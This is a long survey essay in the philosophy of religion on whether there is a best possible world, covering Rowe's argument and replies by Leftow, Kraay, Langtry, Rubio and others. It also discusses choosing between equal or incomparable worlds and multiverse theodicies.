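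In an earlier exchange, Rowe had described a Thor who would accept nothing below world 888. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask why he chooses that minimum. If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, he has the same kind of reason to reject 888 for 889. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. To be better than Jove, he needs a respectable moral principle that excludes the lower worlds without requiring him to reject every world for a better one. "No world with pointless suffering" might be such a principle. But if there are only finitely many such principles, we can suppose that Jove follows the strictest, and then Thor can't have a higher standard. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to believe there are infinitely many.

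Rowe answers that an infinite supply of principles may be odd, but that this doesn't make it impossible. He also doubts that his argument needs infinitely many principles, because Jove and Thor can share a principle and still disagree about which worlds are acceptable. Both can follow the rule of never creating a world worse than they judge acceptable when they could create a better one.

Yu argues that anyone who thinks there is no best world should also accept that there is no highest standard. If happiness can always increase, a creator could insist on at least a thousand happy people, or a thousand and one, and so on without end. Jove must therefore choose a standard before he can number the worlds. If he chooses it at random, he must first decide which standards are acceptable, which requires a further standard. Yu thinks this regress makes the story incoherent.

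The Howard-Snyders could say that Jove ends the regress by picking a standard arbitrarily, just as he could have picked a world. Yu is right that there is always a stricter standard, but it doesn't follow that a creator with a stricter standard is always better. Someone who refuses anything below world 1,000,000 does seem better than someone content with a single moment of animal pleasure, but it is much less clear that someone who insists on two trillion flourishing people is better than someone who insists on one trillion. Rowe's examples are convincing near the bottom of the series, but his argument requires the same judgment throughout it.

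### Creatures' free choices and moral luck

Jove leaves the outcome to a machine, whereas Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, argues that God leaves part of it to his creatures, if they have free will and nothing determines their choices in advance. Two equally good creators could then begin in exactly the same way and end up with worlds of different value, because the creatures in one behaved better.

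In the second part of *No best world*, Leftow argues that creatures' free will is enough to block Rowe's argument. He discusses moral luck, in which something outside a person's control affects how much praise or blame they deserve. He imagines two equally generous people who each set out to give £1,000 to a friend in need. One hands over a bag of notes. The other has cerebral palsy and loses hold of the bag, and the wind scatters the money. The first person has done more good without being more generous.

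Kraay replies that Leftow counts too much as God's product. What free creatures do is not part of what God produced in creating them, just as what grown children do is not part of what their parents produced in having them. We should ask whether God could have improved *his own* contribution, and it seems he could, for example by making more happy creatures or more beautiful things. A believer might answer that God deliberately holds back so that creatures can improve the world themselves. Kraay grants that this could justify God in leaving some good undone, but other improvements would take nothing away from anyone's opportunities, such as adding Swinburne's extra creatures, who are too far away to disturb anybody.

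Kraay's reply succeeds if there is no upper limit on how good the things God controls can be. Leftow's position would be stronger if there were a limit, so that only creatures could make the world any better, but most people who deny that there is a best world would not accept such a limit.

Leftow also doubts that making a better world is always a kinder act. Suppose two lifeless worlds are identical except that one has an extra grain of sand on a beach. If a grain of sand is a good thing, that world is very slightly better, but its maker has not been more generous to anyone. This is a good counterexample to the general claim that a better product means a morally better act, but it is less useful against Rowe, because the improvements that persuade people there is no best world are mostly extra or happier lives, which somebody would enjoy.

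### Is a shortfall a defect if nobody could avoid it?

William Hasker defends God without appealing to free will. If there is no best world, God necessarily does not do the best he can, and everyone agrees that this is no fault, since nobody can do what is logically impossible. It is just as necessary that God could have done better than he did, because this would be true whichever world he made. Hasker concludes that God is not at fault for this either.

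Kraay thinks Hasker has overlooked the difference between making the best world and making a better one. If there is no best world, making one is no more a task than drawing a square circle, but God could still have made a better world than the one he made, whichever he made. Similarly, in a game where the player who names the larger whole number wins, nobody can name the largest number, but a player who says "three" could easily have named a larger one.

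Nobody would blame a player for failing to make an unbeatable move in a game that has none. Hasker's argument protects God from blame, but Rowe does not accuse God of wrongdoing. Rowe concludes that a creator whom nobody could surpass is impossible, and the game may illustrate exactly that point, since an unbeatable move is impossible too.

A believer could accept that conclusion and claim less for God. Kraay tentatively suggests a God who is almighty, all-knowing, and better than every other being in every possible world, but who in each world could have been better himself. This God might also make only Adams worlds, so that no creature could complain. Leftow reports that Philip Quinn, who used an argument like Rowe's, called his own view "pretty-impressive-being theism". No one has shown this position to be incoherent, but it gives up the definition of God as the greatest possible being,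 and many believers would not recognize the result as God.

### Genies, heaven and an endless apple

Rowe's problem also arises for choosers other than God. Suppose a genie offers to raise your welfare to any finite level you name. If you say 1,000, you would have been better off saying 1,001, and so on for every number, but you would still be foolish to refuse the offer.

Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, discusses a similar offer from a superior being to prolong your life by any finite number of good days. He argues that choosing the next number up can't always be more rational.

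1. A sound theory of rational choice recommends against an option if some other option is more rational.
2. If naming the next number were always more rational, the theory would recommend against every number.
3. But the theory must recommend naming some number, because refusing the offer is far worse.
4. No sound theory recommends naming a number and also recommends against each number.
5. So there is at least one number for which naming the next one is not more rational, even though you would live a day longer.

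Langtry thinks this reasoning holds for morality as well as self-interest, because it also applies to a guardian who may choose how many good days a child will have. He concludes that God's being able to choose a better *world* does not mean he could have *chosen better*, and that God should therefore satisfice.

To decide how many extra days are enough, Langtry suggests finding the point at which your life would no longer be disappointing by your own deepest values, then going far beyond it, perhaps a thousand times as far. Reaching that point might take time to make peace with relatives you have quarrelled with, for instance. A creator could do the same with worlds, if their value depends mainly on things like just communities, a rich culture and friendship. Langtry concedes that if a world's value were just the sum of everyone's pleasures, there would be no principled place to draw the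 line.

Langtry anticipates that Rowe would compare two creators, Alice and Beryl, who both follow this advice. Beryl demands much more than Alice before she calls a world good enough, so Rowe might conclude that Beryl is better. Langtry replies that if a higher standard were always better, a sound theory would imply that a creator should not hold any standard at all, which is the same absurdity as before.

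The weak point is the first step. We usually advise against an option when a better one is available, but perhaps we should do so only when there is some option we wouldn't advise against. We could then say that naming a million days is wiser than naming a thousand, and naming two million wiser still, without calling a million a mistake. If that is right, Rowe can keep his endless ranking of choices and choosers.

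Even so, Langtry's example makes Rowe's view look strange. If a more rational chooser is possible whatever number someone picks, then nobody who accepts the offer can be perfectly rational, and refusing it is worse. The offer would make perfect rationality impossible just because there is no limit to the good someone could choose.

Two further puzzles show why "always take something better" is a dangerous rule. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, takes them from recent work on decision theory. In one, St Peter's Offer, you have just died and may spend as many days in heaven as you like. You claim each day by making a mark in an infinitely long notebook, but you must make the marks in hell. Another mark always seems worth the trouble, but if you never stop, you stay in hell forever.

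In Satan's Apple, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may safely eat any finite number of them, but if she eats them all, God will expel her from paradise. For each piece, she does better to eat it, whatever she decides about the others. If she follows that reasoning for every piece, she eats the whole apple and loses paradise. To stay, she has to leave infinitely many pieces uneaten, although she could always have safely eaten one more.

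God would be in Eve's position if there were no best world. He could always find a better world than the one he was considering, and if he kept looking for ever he would create nothing.

### Rubio's paradox of creation

Rules that always require the better option lead to disaster in these cases, so Rubio proposes three weaker norms that seem hard to deny.

- *Never take the worst.* If you have more than one option, don't choose one that every other option beats.
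- *Nothing worse than the forbidden.* If you may not choose an option, you may not choose anything it beats.
- *Removing options changes nothing.* If an option is worth choosing from a long list, it is still worth choosing when someone removes other options from the list.

He adds that a world is possible only if God could have created it, a claim much like the one behind modal collapse. Since God cannot act wrongly or irrationally, any world that it would be wrong or irrational for him to create is impossible.

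Now suppose the worlds have whole-number values with no highest and no lowest, and that God may not create a world worth 4. By the second norm, he may not create anything worth less than 4 either. All these worlds are therefore impossible, so they are not really among God's options. The worst options left are the worlds worth 5. By the first norm, God may not create those, so they are impossible too. The same reasoning then rules out the worlds worth 6, and so on up the series. It follows that no world is possible, which contradicts the fact that one is actual.

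Rubio has a second version that does not remove worlds one level at a time. In it, God has to choose between some world, say one worth 1,000,000, and all the worlds that are better. He may not choose that world, because it is the worst on this shorter list. But by the third norm, if it had been worth choosing from the full list, it would still be worth choosing from the shorter one. So it was not worth choosing from the full list either. The same reasoning applies to every other world.

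Leaving some things to chance or to free creatures doesn't avoid the paradox. God would then choose laws, starting conditions and a plan for responding to whatever happens, and Rubio says we can rank these packages as we rank gambles. If there is a better package for every one God could choose, the same paradox arises.

A defender of satisficing will reject one of the norms. Suppose God may choose the world worth 1,000,000 from the full list because it is good enough. If it is still good enough when all the worse worlds are removed, then it is sometimes permissible to take the worst option. If it isn't, then removing options can change whether a choice is permissible. The third norm has exceptions in ordinary life. A polite guest will take a slice of cake when two are left, but not when there is only one.

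Rubio defends the first norm by pointing out that there is less reason to choose the worst option than any other. He also objects to rules that set a fixed level as good enough. Suppose that level is $77, and someone lets you fill in a cheque for any amount below $77, including any fraction of a cent. No amount you can write is good enough, and there is no largest amount to settle for, so the rule doesn't help you choose.

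The cheque case shows that a fixed threshold can't settle every choice with no best option. But the rule may still be correct when some options pass the threshold, and God would have endlessly many of those. Rubio reasonably wants a single set of rules that covers Eve, the cheque and God, though a believer may prefer an incomplete theory of choice to the conclusion that no world is possible.

A believer could also deny that the series of better worlds is endless. Rowe borrows Thomas Morris's description of God as a "delimiter of possibilities", which means that some worlds we can conceive of aren't really possible, because a perfect God would never create them. Rowe points out that if Principle B is true and God exists, the endless series must only seem possible. Our world would then be the best possible one. This is Leibniz's conclusion, and Rowe expects few people to accept it when they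 consider how terrible the world's evils are.

### A God bound by no norms

Rubio's own solution is that no world is off limits to God. He takes this from the philosopher and theologian Marilyn McCord Adams, who argued that God has no obligations to creatures. In her view, the gap between God and creatures is too great for them to share a network of rights and duties. Rubio reaches a similar conclusion from the logic of choice. If no norm of morality or rationality applies when God chooses a world, the paradox does not arise. God must be exempt even from the rule against taking the worst option, because that rule, together with the norm about removing options and the claim about possibility, is enough to produce the second version of the paradox.

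This solution keeps a great many worlds possible, including the terrible ones that Guleserian thought a perfect God would exclude. Rubio accepts that it would not be irrational or immoral for God to create an arbitrarily bad world, and that no gamble with creatures' lives would be too risky for God to take.

Rubio denies that God would therefore act at random. A reason can make an action sensible without requiring it, so God may have had good reasons for creating this world. But on this view God's reasons never rule anything out, not even a world of animals in constant agony or a world whose people trust God and are all betrayed. Believers who expect God to keep his promises, or to care what becomes of them, usually think his goodness gives them grounds to expect it. Rubio's God might keep his promises and care about believers, but his goodness would not guarantee that he would.

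The solution also probably does not answer Rowe. He can repeat his reply to Robert Adams that a creator can be better for making a better world even if it has no duty to make one. Even if no norm forbids God to create the world of tormented animals, most of us would still think that a creator who made a happy world instead was better. Rubio could deny that a creator's choice of world shows anything about how good the creator is, but then it is hard to explain what believers mean when they call God perfectly good.

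## Choosing between equal or incomparable worlds

Rowe's argument applies only if every world has a better one. If some world is unsurpassed, God can make it. But if there is one such world, there are probably many. Strickland, in *God's problem of multiple choice*, imagines two worlds that differ only in where one pebble lies. Moving the pebble seems unlikely to make a world better or worse. God would then have to choose between equally good worlds, yet a perfectly rational being seems to need a reason for its choices.

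Worlds can also be unsurpassed without being equal, because some things may be too different to rank.

### Teresa's two careers

William Mann adapts an example by Joseph Raz, in which Teresa can either serve the dying poor in Calcutta or become a successful opera singer. She can't do both properly, and Mann thinks neither career is better than the other. Kraay (2011), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World*, explains why Mann also denies that they are equally good.

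1. If the two careers were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better of the two.
2. One more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would improve the operatic career.
3. But it would be absurd to say that this one performance makes the operatic career better than the one in Calcutta.
4. So the careers were not exactly equal.

Mann concludes that the careers are incomparable. This follows only if "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways two comparable things can be related. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth, which she calls being on a par. Her best-known argument is about artists, but it works for Teresa too. Suppose a singer is so bad that everyone would rank her career below the work in Calcutta, and her singing then improves a tiny bit at a time until she is as good a singer as Teresa. It is hard to believe that one tiny improvement could make her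 career incomparable with the work in Calcutta. If none could, Teresa's two careers are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal.

A sceptic may say that the test only reveals our ignorance. Suppose two large jars seem to hold about the same number of coins. If someone adds a coin to one, we still can't tell which holds more, but there is a fact about which does. Likewise, one of Teresa's careers may have been slightly better all along. This matters in God's case because he would know the answer. The test can support incomparability or parity only if we have reason to think our hesitation isn't just ignorance.

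### Are whole worlds like this?

The best reason for thinking that some worlds are incomparable is that there are many kinds of value and perhaps no correct way to weigh them. Chang gives the example of two philosophers, Eunice and Janice. Suppose Eunice scores 9 for originality and 5 for clarity, while Janice scores 5 and 9. If originality counts double, Eunice wins by 23 to 19. If clarity counts double, Janice wins by the same score. If neither weighting is correct, perhaps neither philosopher is better. Leibniz never specified how God weighs order, variety and happiness against each other, and there may be no correct weighting.

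Kraay also considers a more radical reason why worlds might be incomparable. Descartes held that God's will determines what is good. If so, God could have willed different standards of value, and worlds with different standards would have no common measure. Leibniz objected that we would then have no reason to praise God for what he did, since he would have been just as praiseworthy for doing the opposite. Kraay adds that God would need a basis for choosing one set of standards over another. If that basis also depended on God's will, he would need a further basis for choosing it, and so on without end.

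There is good reason to doubt that the best worlds are like Teresa's careers. Teresa has only one life, but a world has room for many people, so she can go to Calcutta while someone else sings Tosca. A world with plenty of both may be better than any world that has much of one and little of the other. If God can make a world that scores 10 for both happiness and knowledge, it is better than both the world that scores 9 for happiness and 5 for knowledge and the one that scores 5 and 9. Kraay mentions this possibility and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks there is such a world. But denying that there is one is also a claim about all the possible worlds, and it seems to need an argument too.

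If there is no single best world, God can still be required to make one that no other world surpasses. Suppose God can make three worlds, which score 4 for happiness and 8 for knowledge, 9 and 5, and 5 and 9. The first is not clearly worse than the second, but it is worse than the third, so God may not make it. Adams, by contrast, allows God to make a world that another surpasses.

Suppose, though, that for every world of one kind there is a better world of that kind, while another kind has a best member, and that no world of the first kind is comparable with any of the second. Langtry thinks God would choose the best member of the second kind, because if he chose any world of the first kind, he would be passing over a better one. Kraay objects that if the worlds themselves are incomparable, it is hard to see how choosing one could be a better act than choosing the other. Langtry's answer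 still seems reasonable, because a chooser who can avoid turning down something better has some reason to do so.

### Buridan's ass and Leibniz's leaves

The traditional example of a choice between equals is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey standing exactly halfway between two identical haystacks. It has no reason to prefer either, so it stays put and starves. Leibniz accepted that the ass would starve if this could happen, but he did not think it could. He argued in *Theodicy* that no one could cut the universe down the middle of the ass so that both halves were exactly alike, so something inside the animal or around it, too slight for us to notice, would always incline it to one side.

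In his letters to Clarke, Leibniz denies that any two things in nature are exactly alike. He tells of a gentleman who searched a garden for two identical leaves and never found them. His deeper argument is that God does nothing without a reason. If two things were exactly alike, God would have no reason to put the first here and the second there instead of the other way round. Clarke answered that in such cases God's will is reason enough. Leibniz thought a will without any motive was a fiction, and no different from chance.

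Even if Leibniz is right that no two leaves are exactly alike, two worlds can differ and still be equally good. So he needs a separate argument against ties. He claims that God would have created nothing if worlds were tied for best, but this relies on the principle of sufficient reason, which someone who accepts ties would question.

Kant tried to rule out equally good worlds directly in his early essay on optimism. He identified a thing's perfection with how much reality it has. He argued that two things can differ only if one has something positive that the other lacks, so two different worlds can't have the same amount of reality. Strickland replies that worlds can differ in ways that have nothing to do with amounts of reality, such as the position of a pebble. Kant also overlooks the possibility that each world has something the other lacks, and that these things contribute equal amounts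 of reality.

Kraay (2008), in *Can God Choose a World at Random?*, points out that God makes some world actual even if he creates nothing, so unlike Buridan's ass, he can't fail to choose. The danger is that he would make a world actual without a sufficient reason, which critics take as evidence that no perfectly rational God made that world.

### Leaving it to chance

Strickland thinks that God could rationally choose at random. He points out that the ass has three options, since it could choose either haystack or decide to starve. It rejects starving as the worst option, so it would be irrational for it to starve because it can't decide between the haystacks. It needs a way to break the deadlock, and the philosopher Otto Neurath suggested drawing lots in such cases.

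This applies only to someone who wants one of the options. If a murderer asks his victim which temple to shoot, the sensible response is to refuse to choose. Similarly, Strickland says that if God had only two equally dreadful worlds available, he would create nothing.

Strickland argues that the random element must come from outside God's will, because a will that acted without a reason would be irrational. He answers three objections to this proposal.

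- Nicholas Rescher objects that God would know the result in advance. Strickland replies that a truly random process has no result to know until it happens.
- Leibniz objects that anyone who tosses a coin needs a reason to assign heads to one option and tails to the other. Strickland replies that some methods need no such assignment, such as a lottery machine that contains the options themselves.
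- There may be several equally good random procedures, so God would have to choose between those too. Strickland replies that God can't make every world but can use every procedure. If there are ten, he can run them all, make the world that comes up most often, and repeat the process if there is no winner.

Kraay thinks the last reply fails. If there is one random procedure, there are endlessly many, because adding 1 to the result, for example, always makes another. God can't choose one of them for a reason, and if he chooses one at random, he needs another procedure to do it. Kraay also objects to combining the results, because there might never be a clear winner and Strickland doesn't explain why the winner would be the right world to make.

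Whether the procedures would produce a winner depends on how many worlds are tied. With two worlds and ten fair procedures, the chance of a five–five draw is about 25 per cent. The chance of three draws in a row is only about 1.5 per cent, so God would almost certainly get a winner soon. But if infinitely many worlds are tied and the procedures favour none of them, the ten procedures will almost certainly select ten different worlds every time, leaving no winner.

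Kraay's objection about choosing a procedure is more serious, but it may show only that God doesn't need one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. A shopper who wants a tin of soup picks one from a shelf of identical tins. She has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that particular one, and nobody thinks she is irrational. If God can pick a procedure in this way, he can pick a world directly.

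Kraay would probably object that only a fact about how the options compare in value can make a choice between them rational. Myron Penner, who later replied to Kraay in *Incommensurability, incomparability, and rational world-choice* (2014), suggested that God is not irrational if he can't avoid choosing between incomparable worlds. Kraay answered that this assumes the disputed claim that a perfectly rational being could be in that position. But the shopper does know that no tin is better than the one she takes, and this is a relevant fact about how the tins compare. Demanding more of her, or of God, seems too strict.

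Picking leaves God free even if freedom requires alternatives, because he could have picked another world. The choice is arbitrary, but that is harmless when the worlds differ only by a pebble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Edward Wierenga's complaint that God would then be free only when it doesn't matter what he does. Senor agrees that freedom to choose between trivially different worlds is superficial, but thinks God could have a more substantial freedom if the worlds differed in important ways. In that case, however, picking seems too casual, just as we would be surprised if Teresa chose her career the way she chooses soup.

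### Preference, admiration and character

Leftow suggests that God may prefer one unsurpassed world to another. He grants that God might have no reason for the preference, but thinks it is more rational to act on a preference than to ignore it and choose arbitrarily. Kraay's doubts about unexplained preferences, which he raised against Adams's God, are less serious here because the preference doesn't have to outweigh the greater value of another world, as it would for Adams's God.

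The preference makes the choice less arbitrary, but we can still ask why God has it. If he has it in every possible world, he always makes the same choice, and modal collapse follows again. If he could have had a different preference, nothing seems to explain why he has this one, and his choice seems to be a matter of chance after all. A believer who thinks God can be free without alternatives may accept the first option, but would have to accept modal collapse too.

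Alexander Pruss proposes that God is impressed by some feature of the world he chooses. For example, God might make a world with more happiness instead of one with more knowledge because its happiness impresses him. This improves on a bare preference because happiness is a good reason to make a world. Pruss thinks it even explains why God chose this world *rather than* the other, which is harder to accept. God understands the value of knowledge just as well, so we would also need to know why happiness impressed him more. Pruss's God is free and has a good reason for what he does, but the choice between his reasons still seems partly arbitrary. The proposal also doesn't help when worlds differ only in where a pebble lies, since a pebble's position isn't impressive.

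Others think the choice expresses God's character, much as a composer's music can be recognizably hers. Draper (2019), in *What If God Makes Hard Choices?*, calls a choice hard if the chooser thinks each option is better in some respects but doesn't think that either is better overall or that they are equally good. Even an all-knowing God might face such choices if one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

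Draper wants to show that God could be perfectly rational by nature and still have morally significant freedom, which is roughly the freedom to do right when one could have done wrong. Suppose one option is morally better and the other more beautiful, and reason doesn't settle which matters more. God could then choose either without being irrational, and he would deserve praise for choosing the morally better one. This would answer Rowe's complaint that we have no basis for praising a God who can't do otherwise. But God's rationality then wouldn't guarantee that he chooses the morally better option, which many believers would find alarming.

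In *What if A Teleological Conception of Value is False?*, Elmore (2024) doubts that God would face choices like this, objecting that Draper treats value only as something to promote, when it is also something to respect. If a more splendid world required a child to suffer, for example, someone who respected the child would not weigh her suffering against the splendour. Elmore's objection is convincing when someone must suffer for the splendour, but it does not rule out hard choices in which nobody does, such as whether to make a world of musicians or a world of mathematicians.

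Luke Wilson replied to Draper in 2022 and defended bare preferences instead. He thinks a God who settled hard choices by preference would deserve more praise and gratitude than Draper's God. This fits Senor's example of the generous aunt, whom we thank because she cares about us, not because she used reason to choose a present.

Character raises the same difficulty as preference. If God's character is the same in every possible world and settles every hard choice, he could not have chosen differently. If it doesn't settle them, it can't fully explain what he chose. Chang's work on hard choices suggests how human beings can avoid this difficulty. When two options are on a par, she thinks, we can create a new reason to choose one by committing ourselves to it. If Teresa commits herself to the dying in Calcutta, she becomes someone for whom they come first. Her choice is free, but it is not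 arbitrary like picking a tin of soup, because she makes it part of who she is. God might commit himself to a world in the same way, but then he would be partly the product of his own choice. Believers who think that God would have been exactly the same if he had created nothing could not accept this.

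## Creating every universe that is good enough

Instead of choosing between musicians and mathematicians, God could make a universe for each. Several philosophers think a perfectly good creator would make every universe that is good enough, and that all these universes together make up the best possible world.

In this proposal, a universe is a collection of things and events that are all connected in space and time. Only God can affect it from outside. A possible world covers everything there is, so it may include one universe, many or none. A world with more than one is a multiverse. *Against Multiverse Theodicies* (Monton 2010) gives the example of a world where Lincoln exists in universe 17 but not in universe 18. This is no more a contradiction than rain in Paris and sunshine in Rome. On the usual version, nobody lives in more than one universe, though people may have counterparts in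 other universes who closely resemble them.

Pittard (2022) finds the basic idea in Augustine, who compared people who wish God had made only better things to someone who looks at the heavens and wishes there were no earth. The heavens would be a reason not to make the earth only if God couldn't make both. According to Kraay and colleagues, the recent discussion began in 1978, when John McHarry suggested that God has made every universe that is better than nothing. In 2003 Donald Turner proposed that God makes every universe with more good than evil in it. In Turner's account, God doesn't need anyone to love, but his love leads him to create beings he can love, and he has the same reason to create any other valuable universe.

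Kraay (2010), in *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, turns the idea into an argument.

1. If a universe is worth creating, a perfectly good and almighty being will create it and keep it in existence.
2. If a universe is not worth creating, such a being will not create it.
3. So God would make a multiverse of all the universes worth creating and no others.
4. Any other world either lacks a universe worth creating or includes one that is not.
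5. Either way, it is worse than this multiverse.
6. So this multiverse is the single best possible world.

Kraay models the first step on Rowe's Principle B. A being that left out a worthwhile universe would have done less good than it could, so a better being would be possible. He treats these principles as plausible starting points and does not defend them in detail.

If the argument works, it answers two complaints. The first is that our universe could obviously have been better. Pruss (2008), in *complication for multiverse theories*, sums up Turner's reply that our universe would be better without some particular evil, and that this better universe exists too, but it is good that both exist. The second complaint is that no world is best. Even if every universe has a better one, God doesn't have to pick one, because he makes them all, just as the collection of all whole numbers leaves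 none out even though there is no largest.

### What a modest universe adds

Suppose there are sixteen possible universes, one for each whole-number value from −5 to +10, and only those with a value above 0 are worth creating. Kraay's God makes the ten universes from +1 to +10. The table compares this with other choices.

| Universes God makes | Number | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
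| +10 only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| +2 to +10 | 9 | 54 | 6 |
| +1 to +10 | 10 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 0 to +10 | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| −1 to +10 | 12 | 54 | 4.5 |

Adding the universe worth +1 raises the total from 54 to 55 but lowers the average from 6 to 5.5. God should create that universe if a world's value is the total value of its universes, but if it is their average value, he should create only the universe worth +10. Kraay replies that it is natural to think a world improves when God adds a good universe to it. This is a natural thought, but it won't persuade someone who already ranks worlds by their averages.

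Judging worlds by their total value also causes problems. In *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, Li and Saad (2023) apply Parfit's reasoning about extra people to extra universes. If adding any worthwhile universe improves a world, the steps that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion also imply that a world of ten universes worth 10 each is worse than one with a vast number of universes worth only slightly more than 1 each. If our own universe is worth 1, then a vast number of universes with almost as many wars and famines as ours would be better than ten universes that are each ten times as good as ours.

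Li and Saad find this conclusion repugnant and infer that adding a worthwhile universe sometimes makes a world worse. They then argue that God would not make the full multiverse. Their main assumption is that whatever makes one world worse also makes equally good or better worlds worse, just as spoiled vegetables ruin a good pizza as well as a mediocre one. A defender of the multiverse should question this assumption, since chocolate spoils a pizza with tomato sauce but might not spoil one without it. Li and Saad answer that universes, unlike toppings, do not affect one another.

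A defender could also accept the conclusion and say that a universe barely worth creating is much better than we imagine, so a vast number of them would not be repugnant. But then our own universe may not be good enough to be worth creating.

### Where to draw the line

Uckelman, in *Against the Theistic Multiverse*, objects that Kraay only moves the old problems from possible worlds to universes. One of those problems may be how to set a standard. Kraay's 2010 argument leaves the threshold unspecified, while Turner requires only that a universe contain more good than evil. Kraay (2012), in *The Theistic Multiverse*, calls Turner's threshold too simple, because a universe might meet it and still contain something God would never permit. For example, billions of people might flourish while one child lives a short life of pure agony.

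Other philosophers have suggested stricter conditions. Parfit requires that there be no injustice and that every life be worth living. Peter Forrest requires that creatures who suffer be amply compensated afterwards and that they would at least consent if they knew the facts. Paul Draper requires that God benefit every creature. These conditions make the threshold more worthy of a good God but harder for our universe to meet.

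Rowe might object that a creator with a higher threshold would always be better, as he said of Thor and Jove. The objection is weaker here than it was for single worlds, because Thor's higher standard replaces worse worlds with better ones, whereas a higher threshold for universes only removes some that were worth having. In our example, raising the threshold from 0 to 3 removes three universes and lowers the total value from 55 to 49. The objection still works for someone who cares about the average value of the universes.

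Kraay also reports a puzzle from Pruss about whether there is a definite list of universes above the threshold. Imagine two universes very close to the threshold. In each, thousands of scientists and philosophers believe, with good reason, that the other doesn't exist. If being right about this would make their universe slightly better, each universe might be good enough only if God does not make the other. God would then have to choose between them after all. Anyone who replies that a true belief doesn't make a universe better has to explain why knowledge has no value here.

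### Why not more copies of the finest universes?

Monton argues that Kraay's multiverse is not the best possible world, because God could add copies. A second universe exactly like the one worth +10 would raise the total from 55 to 65, a third would raise it to 75, and so on without end. Rubio points out that for any infinite number there is a larger one, so even if God made infinitely many copies, God could have made more.

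McHarry and Turner try to rule out duplicate universes by assuming that no two things can be exactly alike, as Leibniz claimed about leaves. Monton finds the assumption implausible. Everyone in this debate except Forrest allows that God could make two universes that differ only in the distance between two particles, so it would be strange if he could not make two in which that distance is the same. Even if the assumption is true, Monton thinks God could get around it by giving each copy a different name in his own mind.

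Perhaps copies are possible but would add no value. Parfit remarks that the Louvre would be a worse collection if copies of the *Mona Lisa* replaced its less good paintings. O'Connor similarly asks why a master craftsman would want to duplicate his work. Monton replies that if John and Jane are happily married, nobody would tell Sam and Sarah that their own happy marriage would add nothing, even if the two marriages were exactly alike. This reply is convincing because people, unlike paintings, have lives that are good for them, so a copy of a happy person is another person whose life is good for them.

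Kraay says it isn't clear what copies add to the debate, since many defenders already accept infinitely many universes. But accepting infinitely many doesn't answer Monton's objection, which is that God could never make every universe, copies included, so there would be no complete multiverse to call the best. Kraay's proposal therefore answers Rowe only if exact copies are impossible or add no value.

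### Our universe and its victims

On Kraay's view, a critic who argues against God must show that our universe is not worth creating at all, rather than just that it could have been better. Rowe's best-known argument from evil concerns a fawn that dies slowly and painfully after a forest fire. A critic could cite the fawn as an example of pointless animal suffering and say that no universe containing such suffering is worth creating. A believer could deny that the suffering is pointless, or that it makes a universe not worth creating. Kraay concludes that the multiverse gives neither side an advantage, because they would have the same disputes about evil when arguing over whether our universe passes the threshold. This seems right, and it means the proposal does much less to explain evil than McHarry and Turner hoped.

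Monton thinks that better universes elsewhere make the suffering in ours harder to justify. He imagines a universe, U, in which a creature suffers for no reason that can be found in U. Another universe, Nice-U, is the same except that the creature's counterpart stops existing for as long as the suffering would have lasted. If God has already made Nice-U, U may still be worth adding, but a second copy of Nice-U would be better, because the only thing U would add that the copy wouldn't is pointless suffering.

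Kraay answers that God does not have to choose between U and Nice-U. If every worthwhile universe makes reality better, God has enough reason to make both. This is a good reply if God can make every worthwhile universe. But if he can always make more copies of Nice-U, he will leave out some worthwhile universes whatever he does, and it is hard to see why he should not leave out U.

Draper's objection is more serious because it does not depend on copies. He argues that a good God must consider how good each life is for the creature who lives it, so the value of a whole universe can't justify giving someone a bad life. The creature in U gains nothing from its counterpart's better luck. Monton sets this objection aside because he thinks defenders of the multiverse knowingly accept this consequence. These defenders could do better by borrowing from Robert Adams and adding that every creature's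 life is worth living and that no creature could have had a better life in another universe.

Thomas Talbott and Peter van Inwagen raise a difficulty for the second claim. They argue that a person who suffers in this universe could surely have lived in one where she suffered less, and that universe would have been worth creating. But she can't live in both, so if God creates this universe he must leave out the other, and the multiverse doesn't contain every universe worth creating. Kraay replies that she could not have lived in any other universe, because this multiverse is the only possible world.

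### Is anything else possible?

Kraay thus accepts modal collapse. This lets him answer Guleserian, since there are no terrible possible worlds for a perfect God to permit. But Almeida (2017), in *The Multiverse and Divine Creation*, argues that Kraay's account of creation then makes no sense. On that account, God surveys the possible universes, creates the good ones and leaves out the rest. If the multiverse is the only possible world, there are no other universes for God to leave out. In our example, the universes worth −5 to 0 would not be possible. Almeida adds that the only possible world is automatically the best one, even if every universe in it is bad.

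Kraay has a partial reply. He argues that God makes these universes because they are worth creating, and that this is why no other world is possible, so he does not start by assuming that the multiverse is necessary. If he is right about God, the multiverse can't consist of bad universes. But he still has to explain what God rejects in declining to make a universe worth −3, if no such universe is possible. He could say with Leibniz that it is possible in itself although God would never make it. Almeida, who reports that Turner later moved toward Leibniz's view, objects that a world God could not possibly make is not a possible world.

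Almeida had objected that if everything happens necessarily, nobody is free or responsible. Monton considers one possible reply, that God had to create these universes but the people in them make free choices, which are part of what makes the universes worth creating. But if nothing settles those choices in advance, God needs some way to be sure that they won't push a universe below the threshold.

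### Lougheed and Blank's defence

In 2018 Timothy Blank proposed a solution for open theists, who believe that God knows everything there is to know but that there are not yet any facts about what people will freely choose. Some universes will fall below the threshold whatever people do, some will stay above it whatever they do, and others could end up above or below it. In Blank's proposal, God creates only universes that are certain to stay above the threshold, including those that might otherwise fall below it but that God has a foolproof plan to rescue.

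Elliot Crozat objected in 2019 that God could not be certain of the result. God may intend to make a good universe and get a terrible one, just as a man may order a dining table from a catalogue and receive a coffee table by mistake. Crozat thinks that if the rescue depends on people freely accepting God's help, God would need middle knowledge to know that they would accept it, and Blank's God lacks that knowledge.

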